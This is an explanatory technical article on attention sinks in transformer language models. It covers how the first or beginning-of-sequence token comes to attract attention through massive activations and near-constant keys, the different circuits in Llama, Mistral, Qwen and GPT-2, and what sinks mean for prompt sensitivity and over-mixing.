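# Attention sinks, the beginning-of-sequence token and prompt sensitivity in language models

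## Attention, the first token and what counts as brittleness

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece, or token, at a time. Almost all current ones are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, which lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes each new one. In most transformer language models, a large share of attention goes to the first token of the input, whether that token is a special marker with no meaning of its own or a word such as "the". Researchers call a token that receives far more attention than its content warrants an *attention sink*. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on the first token, describes the attention that token receives as disproportionate and independent of content.

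The sink has practical consequences. Many models expect a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every input, and some behave differently when it is missing. Language models are also brittle more broadly, meaning that their output can change when an edit to the input leaves the task the same, such as replacing a colon with an arrow. Newer designs weaken the sink. One of them is gated attention, which multiplies the output of attention by a learned, input-dependent factor between 0 and 1. Whether models with these designs are also less brittle depends on how much of the brittleness comes from the sink.

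### How attention works

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Key Concepts*, in the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which becomes "token" and "ization", and puts the average English token at three to four characters. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each layer computes two updates to each vector and adds them to it, so the vector at any depth is a running sum of the earlier layers' contributions, called the *residual stream*. One update comes from an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and the other from a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities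 for the next token.

The attention step consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together determine how much position $i$ draws on position $j$, and the value at $j$ is the information that it receives. The head computes a score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A *causal mask* then sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so that no token can draw on later text. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into attention weights:

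$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij} = 1$$

The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Another learned matrix then combines the outputs of all heads, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

The attention weights for each query must sum to one, so a head has to distribute its full weight even when nothing in the preceding text is relevant to the current token. The head can still add almost nothing to the current token's representation if that weight falls on a token whose value vector is near zero, because the weighted sum is then small too. This is called a *no-op*.

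The first token is a convenient place for spare attention weight because the mask leaves it visible from every later position, while other tokens are visible only to the positions that follow them. The mask also leaves the first token with only itself to attend to, so its weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head of every layer. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the sink to a circuit in the first two blocks that uses this asymmetry.

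### The discovery of the sink

Two related numbers measure how well a model predicts text. The *loss* is the average, over all predicted tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training consists of lowering it. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{t=2}^{C} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

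Here $C$ is the number of tokens in the text. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no earlier tokens to predict it from. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 5 corresponds to an even choice among five tokens at each step.

The term "attention sink" comes from work on making language models handle conversations longer than the texts they were trained on. A model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with the conversation. An obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5,158, which is useless. With the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, it was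 5.40.

The cache was the same size in both runs, and four tokens from the opening of a long book can hardly help predict a sentence near its end. To check that the tokens' meaning was irrelevant, the researchers replaced them with four linebreaks, and perplexity was 5.60. The model depended on having tokens in the first positions, almost regardless of which tokens they were.

The softmax formula explains the collapse. If the first token holds 80% of a head's attention weight, its term makes up 80% of the denominator, so deleting it multiplies every other weight by five. The head then adds information from the other tokens to the residual stream much more strongly than it normally would, and this happens in many heads at once.

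Removing the initial tokens hurt some models much more than others. Perplexity reached 3,360 in Llama-2-7B and 460 in MPT-7B, but only 17.9 in Falcon-7B, which scored 12.1 with the tokens restored. Restoring one token was enough for Falcon and MPT, but Llama-2-7B needed about four. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to Meta adding a start marker to the training text before cutting it into chunks, so that most chunks began with an arbitrary token and no single token could become the attention sink. Their method, StreamingLLM, always keeps a few initial tokens, and with it several model families predicted text stably over 4 million tokens. It does not extend a model's memory, because everything between the first tokens and the recent ones is still lost.

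In MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, his later account of the work, Xiao says he took the word "sink" from graph theory, where it means a node with arrows coming in and none going out. He credits Clark and colleagues, who found in 2019 that many heads in BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions, put their attention on separator markers and full stops. They suggested that this served as a no-op. GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019, also has a sink on the first token. By April 2026, Su, Zhang and colleagues had surveyed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, which covers image models as well.

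### Two ways to measure it

Studies report the strength of the sink in two ways, and they are easy to confuse. The *first-token attention share* is the average fraction of attention weight that goes to the first token, taken over positions, heads and layers. The *sink rate* is the percentage of heads whose own average exceeds a chosen threshold. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the second measure. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and a text of $T$ tokens, they compute

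$$\alpha^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a^{l,h}_{i1}$$

and count the head as a sink head if $\alpha^{l,h}$ is above 0.3, using texts of 64 tokens. On this measure GPT2-XL has a sink rate of 77%, Llama-2-7B of 92% and Llama-3-8B of 99%. The chat version of Llama-3-8B is also at 99%, so further training for conversation hardly touches the sink.

A single head processing four tokens shows how the two measures can differ. Each row gives the attention weights for one token, and the zeros come from the causal mask.

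| | The | capital | of | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **capital** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **of** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **France** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first column averages 0.8. If this head were the whole model, the first-token attention share would be 80% and the sink rate 100%. If a design change then halved the three lower entries of that column and moved the weight elsewhere, the share would fall to 52.5%, but the sink rate would stay at 100% because the head would still be above the threshold. If the change instead cut those entries to 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the share would fall to 27.5% and the sink rate to zero.

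With many heads, the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. If half of a model's heads give the first token 90% of their attention on average and the other half give it 10%, the model has a share of 50% and a sink rate of 50%. A model in which every head averages 35% has a lower share, 35%, but a sink rate of 100%. When researchers report that a design "removes" the sink, it is therefore worth checking which measure fell.

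The average also depends on text length, so figures are comparable only between texts of equal length. Every head has the 1.0 in the top left corner, which in a text of four tokens guarantees an average of at least 25%. A head that spread its weight evenly would score 52% on four tokens and about 7% on 64. Gu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. Peng and colleagues add that an average over all layers can hide a change confined to the first few.

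Both measures use only attention weights. A heavily attended first token might in principle carry information that the heads use, so Su and colleagues define a sink by the mismatch between how much attention a token gets and how little it contributes.

### BOS tokens, chat templates and system prompts

The first token depends on the model family and on the software around the model. A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, and a *chat template* specifies the fixed special tokens and role labels that wrap around the messages. The documentation for Meta's *Llama 3.1* gives an example in which the user asks "What is the capital of France?". The user types only this question and doesn't see the rest of the prompt. The sequence opens with a begin-of-text marker, which is the BOS token. The word "system" follows between two header markers, and then the *system prompt*,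 the instructions that set the model's role and rules before the conversation starts. Here it consists of two lines with dates and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". After an end-of-turn marker, the label "user" introduces the question. Another end-of-turn marker and the label "assistant" follow, and the model writes its answer from there.

Meta's Llama models all expect a BOS token. In *Llama 3*, Meta equates the model's begin-of-text marker with a BOS token, and the formats for *Llama 4* start with the same marker. Input to Mistral's models also begins with a BOS token, as the example in Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows. Google's Gemma expects one too. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) lists the need to add the BOS token first among the faults in how people were running the model. In a Gemma-derived settings file hosted by Hugging Face, the template inserts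 the token before anything else.

Qwen has no BOS token. Its training data has an end-of-document marker after each text but no fixed token at the start of a sequence. A formatted Qwen chat always begins with the marker that starts a turn, while plain text without the chat template begins with whatever word comes first. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, notes that the tokenizer for Pythia, a family of research models, defines a BOS token but does not add it automatically, whereas the Llama 3.2 tokenizer does add one automatically.

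A model can also have a BOS token in its vocabulary without having regularly seen it in first position during training. Developers commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into equal chunks, so a chunk can start in the middle of a sentence and the BOS token can appear partway through. Software can add the token twice. Hugging Face warns that chat templates already contain the special tokens a model needs, so a tokenizer that adds its own will often duplicate them and hurt performance.

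### Three kinds of sensitivity

People who complain that a model is sensitive to its prompt may be describing different problems, and the attention sink is more relevant to some of them than to others.

Removing the BOS token while leaving every visible word unchanged tests whether a model depends on it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), drawing on work by Barbero and colleagues, notes that this can substantially degrade models trained to rely on the token. But depending on the BOS token is a separate property from having a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the BOS token with the sixteenth token and found sinks both at the BOS token's new position and at the ordinary token now in first place. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Llama models kept most of their sink without the BOS token, while Mistral-7B lost nearly all of it. Qwen has no BOS token to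 depend on, though it could come to depend on the turn marker that its template always puts first.

Tests of sensitivity to formatting keep the task and its content and change only the layout, for example by replacing a colon with an arrow or separating the examples with a blank line. Liu describes these changes as meaning-preserving and contrasts them with a failure caused by the content of the examples. When all eight worked examples in a prompt had the same label, six models answered at most 12% of the opposite-label test questions correctly. Liu tested the Pythia models across five layouts, and their accuracy was zero in every one. Using the wrong chat template is closer to a formatting change because the question stays the same, but it also removes markers that the model saw throughout its chat training. Hugging Face describes two chat models built from the same Mistral-7B base with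 different role markers, and expects either model to perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

Models also respond to what a system prompt says, which is often the purpose of having one. Meta recommends a system prompt for Llama 4 to reduce needless refusals and preachy language. According to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, a system instruction to think less can cut the number of reasoning tokens by about 20%. A model that ignored such instructions would be less sensitive but also less useful. Sensitivity counts as brittleness only when the output changes in a way that the instruction gave no reason for. For example, a system prompt that asks for the style of a pirate should change the wording of an answer but not the result of a multiplication.

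A single setting in testing software can run a Llama chat model without its template, which removes the role markers, may remove the BOS token, and drops any system text that the template supplied. The documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a common program for testing language models, lists the question layout, chat template and system instruction as separate settings, so a tester can vary one at a time. Testers need to check the BOS token separately, because a template may or may not supply it.

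## How the first token comes to attract attention

In Llama-2-7B, the first token receives little attention in the first two layers and a large share of it from the third layer onwards. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the first token's vector jumps at the same depth. The cause must therefore lie in the first two layers, and several groups have traced it step by step. The causal mask makes the first token's attention output slightly different from that of any other token. A feed-forward network amplifies this difference into a few enormous values. Normalization then converts these values into a key that is almost the same for every input and that most queries match.

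Most of this work is on Llama-style models. In GPT-2, a different circuit produces the same result, and in some models the BOS token can produce a sink at any position.

### An output that is not an average

Because the first token attends only to itself, its attention output is its own value vector, unmixed with any other. Peng and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much difference this makes. They suppose that every value vector has length 1 and consists of a part that all tokens share and a part of its own:

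$$v_j = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;s_j$$

Here $u$ is the shared direction, $s_j$ is a random direction at right angles to it, and $a$ sets how much the tokens have in common. If a token gives weight $p_j$ to each token $j$ that it can attend to, the expected squared length of its output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_j p_j v_j\Big\|^2 = a^2 + (1-a^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

The shared parts all point the same way and survive averaging in full, while the individual parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel.

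Suppose $a^2 = 0.6$. The first token has a single attention weight of 1, so its expected squared length is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1$. A token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens has ten weights of 0.1, whose squares add up to 0.1, so its expected squared length is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.64$. For a token that puts half its weight on itself and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, the expected squared length is about 0.71.

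Real models show the same decline. Peng and colleagues measured the length of the attention output in the first layer of three Llama models, without a BOS token:

| | First token | Token with 8 before it | Token with 64 before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 1.37 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

The difference between the first and last columns is between 16% and 32%, which is tiny compared with the change in the first token a layer later. Length alone is probably not the signal, either. When Li and colleagues multiplied the whole attention output of the token at index 10 in Llama-2-7B by a constant, no sink formed. The token did become a sink when they multiplied only the output's deviation from the average value vector, and a larger multiplier made the sink stronger.

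Peng and colleagues' formula may explain why the two tests came out differently. In the example above, the individual part accounts for 40% of the first token's squared length but only about 6% of the averaging token's (0.04 out of 0.64). Multiplying the whole output leaves that 6% unchanged, whereas multiplying only the deviation raises it towards the first token's 40%.

If the first token becomes a sink because its output is unmixed, any token that attends only to itself should become one too. Li and colleagues blocked the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports a similar test on five models, again without a BOS token. Forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself raised the sink rate at that position from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B, 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, 51% in Qwen2-7B and 47% in Pythia-1B. In Mistral-7B,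 the rate rose only from 4% to 15%. Applying the change in three early layers produced at least 90% of the effect, while applying it in middle or late layers produced almost none.

The position number seems to matter little in these models, which encode positions by rotating queries and keys (RoPE). When the researchers gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, the sink barely changed in four of the models and grew slightly in Mistral.

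A run of one repeated word gives further support, because averaging identical vectors returns the same vector, so the output is also unmixed. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that the first attention layer of Llama-2 cannot distinguish a long run of copies from a first token. Later layers then process each copy as if it were at the start of the text.

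### From a small difference to a massive activation

The next step happens in a feed-forward network, and it produces *massive activations*, values in a token's vector that are orders of magnitude larger than the typical value. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out the arithmetic for Llama-2-7B. A feed-forward network of this type multiplies its input by two matrices and passes one of the results through a smooth function. It then multiplies the two results together entry by entry and applies a third matrix. For the first token the smooth function changes almost nothing, so each output is roughly a sum of products of two linear functions of the input. In a handful of output channels a single direction $s$ dominates that sum, and the output for channel $k$ is approximately

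$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalized input and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number fixed by the weights.

The square makes the network highly selective. An input whose cosine similarity with $s$ is 0.9 produces 81 times the output of one whose similarity is 0.1. The affected channels share nearly the same $s$, so they become large together, in nearly fixed proportions. The result therefore points in almost the same direction whichever token triggered it.

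Other groups found the same step by looking at individual neurons. Li and colleagues traced the growth in Llama-2-7B to a neuron in the second layer that responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones. Its output weights are close to zero in all but a few dimensions, which receive nearly all of its output. Yona and colleagues describe two stages, in which the first attention layer marks the first token and a neuron in a later layer amplifies the mark. When they set the output of such neurons to zero, the first token's vector became much shorter. Peng and colleagues compared the first token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B across 1,024 texts, without a BOS token. After two layers the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, although the texts began with different words.

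An unmixed output explains why the first token is different, but not why so many different words end up pointing in the direction the amplifier responds to. Because the first token's weight on itself is always 1, the whole attention step amounts to multiplying its vector by the same matrix for every prompt. Sun and colleagues suggest that training can shape this matrix so that it turns almost any word towards $s$. They checked this by putting each vocabulary item in first position. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items produced massive activations, and the proportion was above 98% in all seven Llama and Qwen models they tested. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

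Full stops and line breaks later in a text can also become sinks. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens attend largely to themselves in the early layers, so their output is only lightly mixed with other tokens' values, like the in-between case in the worked example. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* treats it as an open question whether unmixed values explain the sinks that occur naturally mid-text.

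The amplification can happen later than the second layer, as in Qwen3-8B, where it happens in the seventh. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations in the smaller Qwen3-4B arise at layer 7, where the first token's values grow several hundredfold, and that the sink begins in the next layer. They attribute the growth to the feed-forward network together with the normalization just before it, which enlarges the first token more than the others. Qwen models have no BOS token, so a fixed starting embedding cannot explain why the result is the same for every input. Peng and colleagues call their mechanism a two-block circuit, which fits the Llama models well, but they also report that the sink in Qwen3-4B becomes prominent only after layer 7.

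Massive activations persist once they form because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Sun and colleagues found that the middle layers typically add values to the affected channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. One or a few blocks near the end of the network then cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign before the model makes its prediction.

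### A nearly constant key

Before every attention step the model normalizes each token's vector. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}}$$

A learned scale for each entry follows, which the example below leaves out.

If a vector has 4,096 entries, the size used in Llama-2-7B, and one entry (the massive activation) is 1,000 while all the others are 1, its root mean square is about 15.7. Normalization therefore reduces the large entry to 63.9 and the others to 0.06. If the large entry were 3,000 instead, normalization would reduce it to 64.0 and the others to 0.02. Tripling the massive activation thus changes its normalized value by less than 1%, but brings the other entries, which hold most of what distinguishes one word from another, even closer to zero.

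Li and colleagues found that just after the massive activation forms in Llama-2-7B, one entry of the first token's normalized vector had a magnitude of 1.26, while the average magnitude was 0.005. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of different tokens that carry massive activations varied before the amplifying step but were almost parallel after it.

A key is the normalized vector multiplied by a learned matrix. If only one entry of the vector matters, the key is close to a multiple of one row of that matrix, and if a few entries matter, it is a fixed mixture of a few rows. Either way, the key depends on the model's weights and hardly at all on the text. The key also stays stable during training. Peng and colleagues show that when a training update pushes a vector sideways, its normalized direction changes in inverse proportion to its length, so a vector 100 times longer turns one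 hundredth as much.

A head can then learn queries that match this fixed key. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, the first token has by far the longest vector in the residual stream, but after normalization and projection its keys are shorter than those of other tokens. Its attention scores are still high because most queries point in nearly the same direction as its key. Its value vectors are also short, so attending to it adds little to the head's output.

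Not every head behaves this way. Li and colleagues compared heads in the layer where the sink appears and found that, in heads whose query matrix has its main direction aligned with the first token's key, nearly 100% of tokens had a positive score with that key. Sun and colleagues found that in heads without a sink, the queries are no closer to the first token's key than to other tokens' keys.

Gu and colleagues concluded that the first key works as a bias, meaning a number added to a score regardless of the text's content. They tested this by training small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings, and giving each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The sink rate on the first token fell from 18% to zero, while 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key. The loss was almost identical, at 3.72 against 3.73, and the massive activations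 disappeared. When the researchers instead fixed the extra value vector at a large size, the sink moved back to the first token. The key therefore attracts attention only if its value vector can be ignored, which fits the no-op explanation.

### Sinks without massive activations

Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, which makes it tempting to assume that removing one will remove the other. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and changing one design choice at a time. Four of the models differed only in their normalization:

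| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the input of each block | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization on the output of each block | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| A squashing function applied to each value separately | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |

The largest activation fell by up to 98%, but the sink rate barely changed in two of the altered models and rose in the third. In the model with the squashing function, the first token was still the default target, so the model had learned another way to give it a distinctive key. One of the training methods that Peng and colleagues propose also produces a stronger sink with much smaller vectors.

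Very large activations can also occur with few attention sinks. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only on positions beyond the first 1,024, the sink rate dropped to 13% and the largest activation rose to 38,470. A huge value in the first token's vector does not create a sink unless the heads also learn queries that match the resulting key.

Sinks can also form without the feed-forward amplifier. A model with attention layers in place of all its feed-forward networks had a sink rate of 74%. Its largest activation, 637, built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step. Head size mattered much more. The sink rate was 46% when keys and queries had 128 numbers each, and 4% when they had 8. Sun and colleagues suggest that small heads lack the room to keep the first token's key separate from all the others.

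Massive activations are therefore a common way to produce the fixed key, but not a necessary one. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models in which most layers use linear attention, which needs less computation, and the rest use full softmax attention. For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." the massive activations appeared at the first word and the first full stop. In models with few full-attention layers, they formed separate spikes just before each of those layers. As the share of full attention grew, the spikes merged into the long plateau seen in ordinary transformers. We would expect this pattern if the large values exist mainly to shape the keys of the full-attention layers, though the position-by-position comparison uses only this one short text.

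### How the sink develops during training

An untrained model has the same causal mask as a trained one, but no amplifier or matching queries. In Gu and colleagues' small models, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step training run, after one to two billion tokens, and then strengthened. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened it. When the researchers trained for the same number of steps on a much smaller set of texts, no sink appeared.

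Larger models take longer to finish forming the sink. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters, with and without a BOS token. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36% with the token and 10% without it. After 100 billion, the rates were similar, at 77% and 80%, so a BOS token speeds up the formation of the sink but is not necessary for it. They attribute the slower start without the token to what the model has to predict at the first position. After a BOS token, the best prediction is always the same, namely how often each word begins a text. Without one, the model must predict the second word from the first, so the first position has to preserve information about its word while the developing circuit tends to erase that information.

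The position of the sink also depends on the training data. Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, and the sink stayed in the first position and became slightly stronger. When they randomized the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second, where the sink rate was 14%, compared with 2% on the first. When they put the same fixed token in second or third place in every text, the sink formed on that token. The mask gives the first position an advantage, so the sink normally forms there, but a different regularity in the data can outweigh that advantage.

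### A different circuit in GPT-2

Unlike Llama, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position (the position embedding) to the token's vector before the first layer, and a learned constant (the query bias) to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) showed in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, depends on both.

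With a query bias $b$, the product of query and key contains a term that doesn't involve the attending token at all:

$$(q_i + b)\cdot k_j = q_i \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j$$

The second term raises or lowers the score of token $j$ by the same amount for every later token. In GPT-2 it is exceptionally large for the first position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the embedding of position 1 into massive activations in three of the 768 dimensions, and the key matrices map those three dimensions onto the query bias in nearly every head.

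The researchers then altered one part at a time and measured how much attention the first position received from tokens in the second half of each text. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens, drawn from ordinary language, mathematics problems and code.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 56% |
| Set three random columns of the key matrices to zero | 56% |
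| Set the three columns for the massive activations to zero | 37% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 28% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25% |
| Remove all position embeddings | 10% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 4% |
| Give position 1 the position embedding of position 2 | 2% |

The last row shows the clearest contrast with Llama. After the change in that row, the first token still attends only to itself, so its attention output is as unmixed as before, but the sink almost disappears. GPT-2 identifies the first position by its embedding, and the asymmetry of the mask is not enough. In the Llama models, changing the position information in the first token's key made almost no difference.

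Ran-Milo and colleagues describe each part of this circuit as individually dispensable, meaning that other architectures lack the part and still have a sink. Llama models have sinks without a query bias, and transformers without feed-forward networks also develop them. So do models without any position encoding, which had a sink rate of 20% in Gu and colleagues' tests, compared with 18% for the same model with RoPE. In GPT-2, the table shows that the sink weakens whenever one part is missing. But this circuit is probably not the whole explanation even for GPT-2, which is small and old by current standards, because some of the changes left a good part of the sink in place.

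### The BOS token as a second route

A single model can also form a sink in more than one way. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* swapped the BOS token with the sixteenth token, and the table gives the sink rates from that experiment.

| | First position, before the swap | First position, after | Sixteenth position, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 99% | 89% | 43% |
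| **Mistral-7B** | 98% | 17% | 64% |

The two rates after the swap can add up to more than 100% because one head can pass the threshold for both positions. In both Llama models, the ordinary word now in first position attracts nearly as much attention as the BOS token did there, but in Mistral most of the sink moves with the BOS token.

Peng and colleagues' figures show that the two routes produce sinks at different layers. Removing the BOS token from Llama-3.1-8B lowers the sink rate over all layers from 94% to 89%, but if the first two layers are excluded, the rate is 95% with or without the token. These averages imply that in the second layer about 99% of heads have a sink when the BOS token is present and almost none do when it is absent. Attention comes before the feed-forward network within each layer, so the BOS token is already a sink before the second layer's amplifier acts. Its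 embedding is the same in every text, so the model can presumably learn to recognize it directly. An ordinary first word has to pass through the amplifier before it becomes a sink, and from the third layer on it makes no difference which route produced the sink.

In Mistral-7B the sink rate falls from 87% to 2% without the BOS token, and excluding the early layers does not change this. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. In long texts the first token drops out of the window, so the model would be less likely to develop a sink based on position. That may be right, but Gu and colleagues trained small models with such windows and still found a sink on the first token of the text unless the window was small. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by training two models of Mistral's size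 that differ only in whether they use sliding-window attention.

A sink can form in several ways, so an attempt to remove it by blocking one may leave another available. Removing the BOS token works in Mistral-7B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. Setting the query biases to zero more than halves the sink in GPT-2, but Llama has no query biases. Changing the normalization suppresses massive activations, which is useful for running models at low numerical precision, but it leaves the sink in place. Ran-Milo and colleagues expect the same difficulty with changes made before training, since a model that lacks one component can learn to build an equivalent sink from the others. A more reliable fix would have to remove the reason that training produces a sink.

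## What the sink does for the model

Training produces a sink through several different circuits, which suggests that models benefit from having one. The sink may let a head do nothing, limit how much tokens mix, or act as a gate on each head. These three main accounts of the benefit overlap, and each has implications for how a model responds to small edits to its prompt.

### A head with nothing to add

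Suppose a head is processing the fourth token of a text. Its score, or logit, for the first token is 5, and the first token's value vector is close to zero. Its scores for the other three tokens, including the fourth token itself, are all 0. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and $e^0 = 1$, the attention weights are

$$a_1 = \frac{148.4}{148.4 + 3} \approx 0.980, \qquad a_2 = a_3 = a_4 = \frac{1}{151.4} \approx 0.0066$$

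The three ordinary tokens together get about 2% of the attention. The other 98% goes to the first token, whose value vector is near zero, so the head's output is roughly $0.0066\,(v_2 + v_3 + v_4)$ and the residual stream hardly changes. Deleting the first token doesn't change the other scores, but it raises each of the three weights to one third. The output is then $0.333\,(v_2 + v_3 + v_4)$, which points in the same direction and is about fifty times as long.

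The same head can still respond when a relevant token appears. If the third token had a score of 10 instead of 0, it would get 99.3% of the attention and the first token 0.7%. The first token's score is therefore a threshold that another score must exceed to activate the head.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a real head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It is active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token. In their example, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head changes a token's representation substantially after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

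Experiments on image models give more direct evidence for the no-op account. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) altered sinks whose value vectors were close to zero. Setting those vectors to exactly zero made little difference to the final layer, but replacing them with an ordinary token's value vector, or removing the attention to the sinks, was disruptive. These heads therefore depended on being able to attend to a token with a near-zero value vector.

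In the deeper layers of one model, however, Fesser and colleagues found some sinks that had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token that attended to them. They call this *broadcasting*. An attention map alone cannot distinguish a broadcasting sink from a no-op, because both receive attention from almost every token. In language models, the first token's value vectors are usually short, which suggests a no-op, but these interventions covered only image models.

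### How far an edit spreads

Attention gives each token a weighted average of other tokens' values, which tends to make the tokens more alike. Over many layers, they can become hard to tell apart, which Barbero and colleagues call *over-mixing*. They argue that a sink slows this because its value is near zero, so a head that attends to it moves little information between tokens.

Their measure of mixing is how much the vector of token $j$ after the last layer changes when the vector of an earlier token $i$ changes slightly at the input. Let $a^{(\ell,h)}_{ji}$ be the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. Adding up the heads gives

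$$w^{(\ell)}_{ji} = \sum_h a^{(\ell,h)}_{ji} + [\,i = j\,]$$

The bracket is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. It represents the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward. For a model with $L$ layers, Barbero and colleagues prove that

$$\left\| \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\| \;\le\; C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} w^{(L)}_{j\,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, w^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, w^{(1)}_{k_1 i}$$

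An edit to token $i$ can reach token $j$ along many paths. In each layer, its effect either stays at its current token or moves to a later token that attends to that token. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, and $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

A sink makes this sum much smaller, even in a model with two layers and one head per layer. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the paths from the second token to the fourth add up to 0.77. If nine tenths of the weight on every other token then moves to the first token, they add up to 0.05. Each attention step on these paths now carries a tenth of its earlier weight, so the path through the third token, which takes two steps, shrinks a hundredfold. Deeper models have paths with more steps, and those shrink even more.

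The bound has an important gap, which is that it treats the attention weights as fixed. Barbero and colleagues assume that queries and keys do not depend on the values, which spares them the derivatives through the softmax. In a real model, editing a token also changes its key, and with it the amount of attention that the token receives. Hankemeier and Schilling (2026), in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, keep both effects in an analysis of attention over time steps in graph networks. For the output $y_j$ of a single head, the full derivative is

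$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = a_{ji}\,W_V + \sum_m v_m \left(\frac{\partial a_{jm}}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top}$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values. The term with $W_V$ comes from the change in the edited token's value, and the sum comes from the change in the weights. The over-mixing bound includes only the change in value.

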